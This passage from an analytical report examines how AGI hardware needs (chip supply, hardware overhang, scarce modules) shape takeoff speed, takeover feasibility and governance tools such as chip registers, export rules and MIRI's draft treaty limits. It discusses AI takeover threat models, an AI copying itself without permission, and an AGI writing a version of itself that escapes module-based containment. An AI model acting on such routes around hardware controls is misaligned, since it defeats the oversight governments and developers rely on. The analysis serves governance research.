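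The hardware would have to arrive in time, though. Forethought estimates that it would take about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist, since Nvidia's revenue from them had been doubling about once a year. If software doubles every 30 days, it doubles 12 times while the hardware doubles once, well short of the one hardware doubling needed for every five software doublings. Software progress would slow to about five doublings a year unless AI also sped up the supply of chips. So for the first few months of a takeoff, the modules already installed would matter far more than any the AI could design.

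### How long new modules take

According to Forethought, a factory can begin printing a new chip design within weeks if the design suits its existing equipment. Making a useful number of chips takes longer, but a developer that needed only enough for its own largest training runs could get them in less than a year by buying a bigger share of the factory's output.

Scarce modules could also become common without any new factories. Greenblatt and Mallen wrote in 2025 that AI chips took up only around 15% of TSMC's most advanced production. If TSMC had used those production lines only for AI chips, instead of also making phone chips and other products, it could have made almost seven times as many. This works only for modules that use the same manufacturing process, so it would help little with modules made from blocks of patterned glass or nanowire networks.

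New factories take years to start production. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, using a process it already used in Taiwan. A module that needed a new process would probably take longer, because a company such as ASML would first have to develop, build and install the machines. Some improvements require basic research on materials before that.

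AI has started to help with chip design. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests pick the best, had removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for multiplying matrices. Google included the change in the design of a forthcoming TPU. This is evidence that AI can improve a chip that experts have already optimised. But the change was small, affected only one circuit, and did not shorten the months between a finished design and a large stock of chips.

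Forethought expects AI to automate chip research later than software research because chip research involves more varied tasks, requires physical experiments, and relies heavily on unwritten knowledge that experienced engineers pass on to their apprentices. AI companies can also collect all the data they need on their own researchers' work, but not on the work of engineers at ASML.

These delays might shrink if a large software explosion came first. In Forethought's rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds much quicker ways to make chips. In its bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and later progress has to wait for industry. The rapid scenario is less likely if the software explosion itself requires a module that hasn't been invented. The missing module makes less difference if an AI that runs well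 on GPUs can first become very capable and then design the module for its successor.

### Hardware overhang

If the module were common, the main worry is that many powerful AI systems would exist almost as soon as the first one did. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which people could divert large quantities of existing hardware to powerful AI as soon as somebody wrote the software.

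Not everyone uses "compute overhang" this way. *taboo compute overhang*, a LessWrong post, says that the term has no agreed definition and that many people take it to mean only that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. That claim is of little use to a forecaster, because very little hardware might be enough with good enough methods. The amount of hardware one laboratory could obtain is more relevant than the world's total supply.

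Several prominent AI researchers had predicted that computers would soon match the brain's processing power cheaply, and that human-level AI would follow within a couple of decades. Shulman and Sandberg made the classic argument about overhangs in response. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), considered what would happen if the hardware arrived without the software. Sandberg summarised their case in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), the day after they presented it.

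They expected a wait because software progress seemed to depend on rare insights and on experiments that have to be run in sequence. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't replace a thousand people working for ten. Since 1970, computers had become about a billion times more powerful and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved as dramatically.

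If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level system will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, leaving little for extra copies, so growth will at first be about as fast as the growth in hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving until someone finds the missing insight. Suppose the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every two years, and the insight comes 20 years after that budget could first have paid for the hardware to run one system. The same budget could then pay for about a thousand copies on the first day.

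Shulman and Sandberg concluded that someone who expects the software soon should expect a gradual takeoff, while someone who expects it late should expect a sudden one. They found it hard to make a coherent case for a takeoff that was both late and smooth. They worried about a sudden takeoff because most societies would be unprepared and the first developer would gain so much from rushing. They also thought few people would pay for protection against it, because after decades of disappointing AI a breakthrough would seem unlikely.

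The usual objection is that an earlier, slightly worse AI would have been able to use the same spare chips. It might have had a weaker algorithm or less training data, but it would have been worth running, and its owners would have bought hardware for it. A long series of such systems, each only a little better than the last, would have used up the overhang before the first AGI appeared.

This objection fails if the missing piece is a single insight without which nothing works well, because systems built before the insight couldn't make good use of the chips. The disagreement is therefore about how much progress comes in large jumps rather than small steps. The growth of AI since 2010 has mostly supported the objection. Each generation of language models has been useful enough for companies to fill data centres with it, so most of the chips an AGI would need are already in use.

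But a company that built an AGI could also use chips that were already busy, by ending customer service on half of its GPUs and running the AGI on them that evening. The earlier systems make the change less surprising and give people practice with weaker AI, but they also give companies a reason to buy hundreds of thousands of accelerators that could later run a better program. If the new program uses each chip ten times as efficiently, its owners get the effect of a tenfold overhang without any idle hardware.

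An AGI that needs a scarce or uninvented module has a much smaller overhang. The world's GPUs would still count, but their number has to be divided by how many times more slowly they run the AGI than the module does. A million GPUs that are each 1,000 times slower are equivalent to 1,000 modules. If they are only ten times slower, they are equivalent to 100,000 modules, and having to use GPUs would hardly restrain anyone.

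Some people who worry about AI have used the idea of an overhang to argue for building AI as fast as possible. They reasoned that if the smartest systems always needed a large part of the world's computing power, no single breakthrough could release thousands of powerful AIs at once, and society would have time to adapt. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, in the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this a bad argument, mainly because nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems safe. The argument also depends on the hardware being common. If an AGI needed a module that didn't exist yet, racing to use up the GPUs would bring the danger closer without removing any overhang in modules.

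### What outsiders would notice

Greenblatt and Mallen care about chip factories partly because other people can see them. Their 75% estimate was the chance that a developer could build an AI capable of takeover without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend. They define takeover as the AI, or a group of people it helps, ending up in control of most resources. They count an AI as capable of takeover if it would have more than a 25% chance of success in a world where nobody else had powerful AI.

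They put the chance that it happens this way at about 60%. That is a little lower than the chance that it is feasible, because a developer might expand chip production without needing to. The gap is small because expanding production is slow and difficult, so a developer who could do without it usually would.

A software explosion is one of several routes to this outcome. The developer could buy many more of the chips that factories already make. Someone could find a much better algorithm, as seemed to happen with reasoning models in 2024. AI could speed up research once, without the speed-up feeding on itself, and that might be enough. Or competitors could be so far behind that the leader has time to go slowly.

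In the comments, one critic doubts the 75% because AI has so far progressed by increasing hardware, algorithms and spending together. Hardware production has always grown more slowly than algorithms have improved, so the past trend already includes that difference, and the critic sees no reason for the gap to widen just as AI becomes dangerous. Another argues that the definition is too loose, because a company with today's AI and a guarantee that nobody else would ever have any might already have a 25% chance of taking over. Greenblatt accepted that his definition was problematic and suggested asking instead whether the AI is so capable that governments and other institutions could no longer prevent a takeover by acting within a few months. The percentages are best read as one informed guess about a question that was not yet clearly defined.

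If the developer needed far more chips, it would sell its AI's work to companies such as ASML. Those sales would make it obvious that AI was transforming the economy, so the suppliers and their governments might use their control of the supply chain to push for stronger safety measures.

A needed module would not always have these effects. Greenblatt and Mallen don't count converting phone-chip factories as increasing chip production, so a developer could order large numbers of a scarce module from TSMC and still meet their condition. A module that hasn't been invented yet would be more visible if it needed a new kind of factory. But if a few thousand were enough for a takeover, the developer might need only one small production line, which could attract less attention than today's GPU data centres. Greenblatt and Mallen are unsure whether a threefold increase in production would alert people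 as much as a tenfold one.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly argues that countries can currently see rival AI projects fairly well because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. It warns that this could change. A module that did the work of a thousand GPUs would be one way that could happen.

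### Who would gain power

Hardware requirements also affect how many people share control. Forethought expects that a software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI chips are, and would concentrate power in whoever owns those chips and the best algorithms. That could be a single company, and its leaders might use the AI to seize power. If progress also needed better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have influence through their role in the supply chain. If it needed many more chips, countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would matter more.

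Under this reasoning, a common module leaves power with today's owners of large data centres, while a scarce or uninvented one gives some power to its suppliers, provided they are independent of the AI companies. If an AI company designed the module itself and bought the factory's entire output for three years, rivals with the same weights could not run them at a useful speed, and the module would extend the company's lead. TSMC could refuse the order, or the Taiwanese or American government could block it, but only if they understood what the module was for.

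### Counting and restricting modules

In the poll by Kokotajlo and Nabeshima, Byrnes suggested that a strange new chip would make government control less far-fetched, even if everybody knew how the algorithm worked. He still considered control "pretty far-fetched", and he expected the advantage to end once somebody reinvented, stole or reverse-engineered the chip.

The advantage is that modules are much harder to copy than files. Someone who steals an AGI's weights can make a thousand copies by the next day, but stealing ten modules provides only those ten. To make more, the thief would need the design, which could be stolen or worked out by taking a chip apart, and a factory with the right equipment. Few factories can make the most advanced chips. An AI that copied itself without permission would also be limited, because its copies could run at a useful speed only where someone had installed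 modules.

Members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team rely on this kind of scarcity when they argue that an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence could work without every country's participation. They claim that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter projects elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that governments find the chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence work, power measurements, inspections and whistleblower tips. They would also track every new chip from the factory.

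If the module didn't exist yet, governments could start the register with the first one made. For gaming GPUs, they would have to find millions of cards that people had already bought in shops. A scarce module already on sale would be somewhere in between, and it would get harder to register the longer it was sold. Scher and colleagues give the spread of hardware as one reason not to delay an agreement.

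A module the size of a playing card would be at least as easy to smuggle as an advanced chip, and existing controls show that even expensive chips are hard to track. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that in November 2026 the American government began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it worried about buyers there passing them on to China and other restricted destinations.

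### Which chips the rules cover

That American rule also covers people who use chips without owning them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The unit, TPP, multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

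990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP

so the limit is about 758 H100s. The rule can also reach chips that are already installed, if a data centre later begins renting them to such a company.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the same rule also removes the export control on the weights of advanced models. It does so by formally rescinding the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had already said it would not enforce. For now, the American government is regulating the hardware an AGI would run on more strictly than its weights. That would make sense if the AGI needed scarce modules, but much less sense if it ran on gaming cards.

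A newly invented module could come under the rule as soon as somebody made it. When an advanced logic chip comes from a designer the government has not approved or authorised, factories must presume that the chip is controlled, and Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. Holland & Knight notes that designers based in some countries, notably Israel, can't count as authorised at all. A start-up's new accelerator would therefore face the presumption if it were an advanced logic chip, but a block of glass that calculates with light might not be one.

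Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sets its limits much lower. It would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total capacity, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. The two limits support each other. Sixteen H100s at full speed do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so an unmonitored group with that many chips would need two years to reach 10^24.

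MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the limit of 16 H100s is meant to exclude most household and personal use, since one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Reaching the limit would take roughly 50 to 160 such PCs. The PC with the added card from the start of this report would be far below it.

The most detailed definitions are in Article II of a related draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It counts GPUs, TPUs, NPUs and other accelerators as AI chips, and possibly hardware adapted to AI from other uses. It covers any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, whether they are in one place or linked to work together. An office with a little over 350 new laptops would exceed that limit if each had one of the fastest laptop NPUs, which do about 90 trillion operations a second, and if those are 8-bit operations. The drafters note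 that an annex would have to define AI chips more precisely, and they would presumably exempt offices.

The definition is also too narrow for some modules. It treats AI chips as a subset of "advanced computer chips", which it limits to integrated circuits made with a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one. It would therefore exclude an analogue accelerator from an older factory, a nanowire network or a piece of glass, however capable the device was. TPP has a related weakness, because calculating it requires a countable number of operations on numbers with a fixed number of bits. These gaps matter little while all frontier AI runs on digital accelerators. A treaty could close them by adding a performance test, such as how fast a device runs a standard model, but a device that suits only one unusual AGI might do badly on that test.

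### The one-GPU learner

Chip controls would be close to useless if somebody discovered a way for an AI running on a single gaming card to learn from experience as efficiently as a person does. There are too many such cards to collect, and one home PC doesn't use enough electricity to stand out.

Byrnes's estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* makes this a serious possibility, even if his 75% is too high. By his figures, a draft like Scher and colleagues' would also miss some training runs that it prohibits. An RTX 4090 running continuously at 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second would take almost four years to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which a training run needs approval. If an AGI needed 20 years of learning at human speed, as Byrnes's comparison with a growing child suggests, the total would be about 5 × 10^22. That run would be illegal without approval,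 but counting large chip clusters would not reveal it.

Twenty years would give governments time to find out in other ways, and someone in a hurry would want to link hundreds of PCs, which would be easier to detect. The danger is greater if the learner starts from an existing open-weight model and needs only weeks. Scher and colleagues partly anticipate this. Their agreement would also restrict research on better AI algorithms and on anything that would make violations harder to detect, and inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Monitoring thousands of researchers is much harder than counting chips, but it might be the only option left for an AGI that runs on common hardware.

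Even a scarce module would not keep an AGI contained forever. Suppose the AGI runs 1,000 times more slowly on a gaming card than on the module. If better algorithms cut the computation it needs by a factor of 3.5 each year, roughly the rate that Greenblatt assumed for training language models, a gaming card would reach the module's original speed after about five and a half years. If the AGI ran only 100 times more slowly, this would take less than four years. AI researchers running on the modules could shorten both periods, because AI can easily check whether it has made a program run faster. One of the most useful jobs the module's owners could give the AGI would be to write a version of itself that didn't need the module. A government that relied on controlling the module would therefore also have to control what its owners asked the AGI to do.
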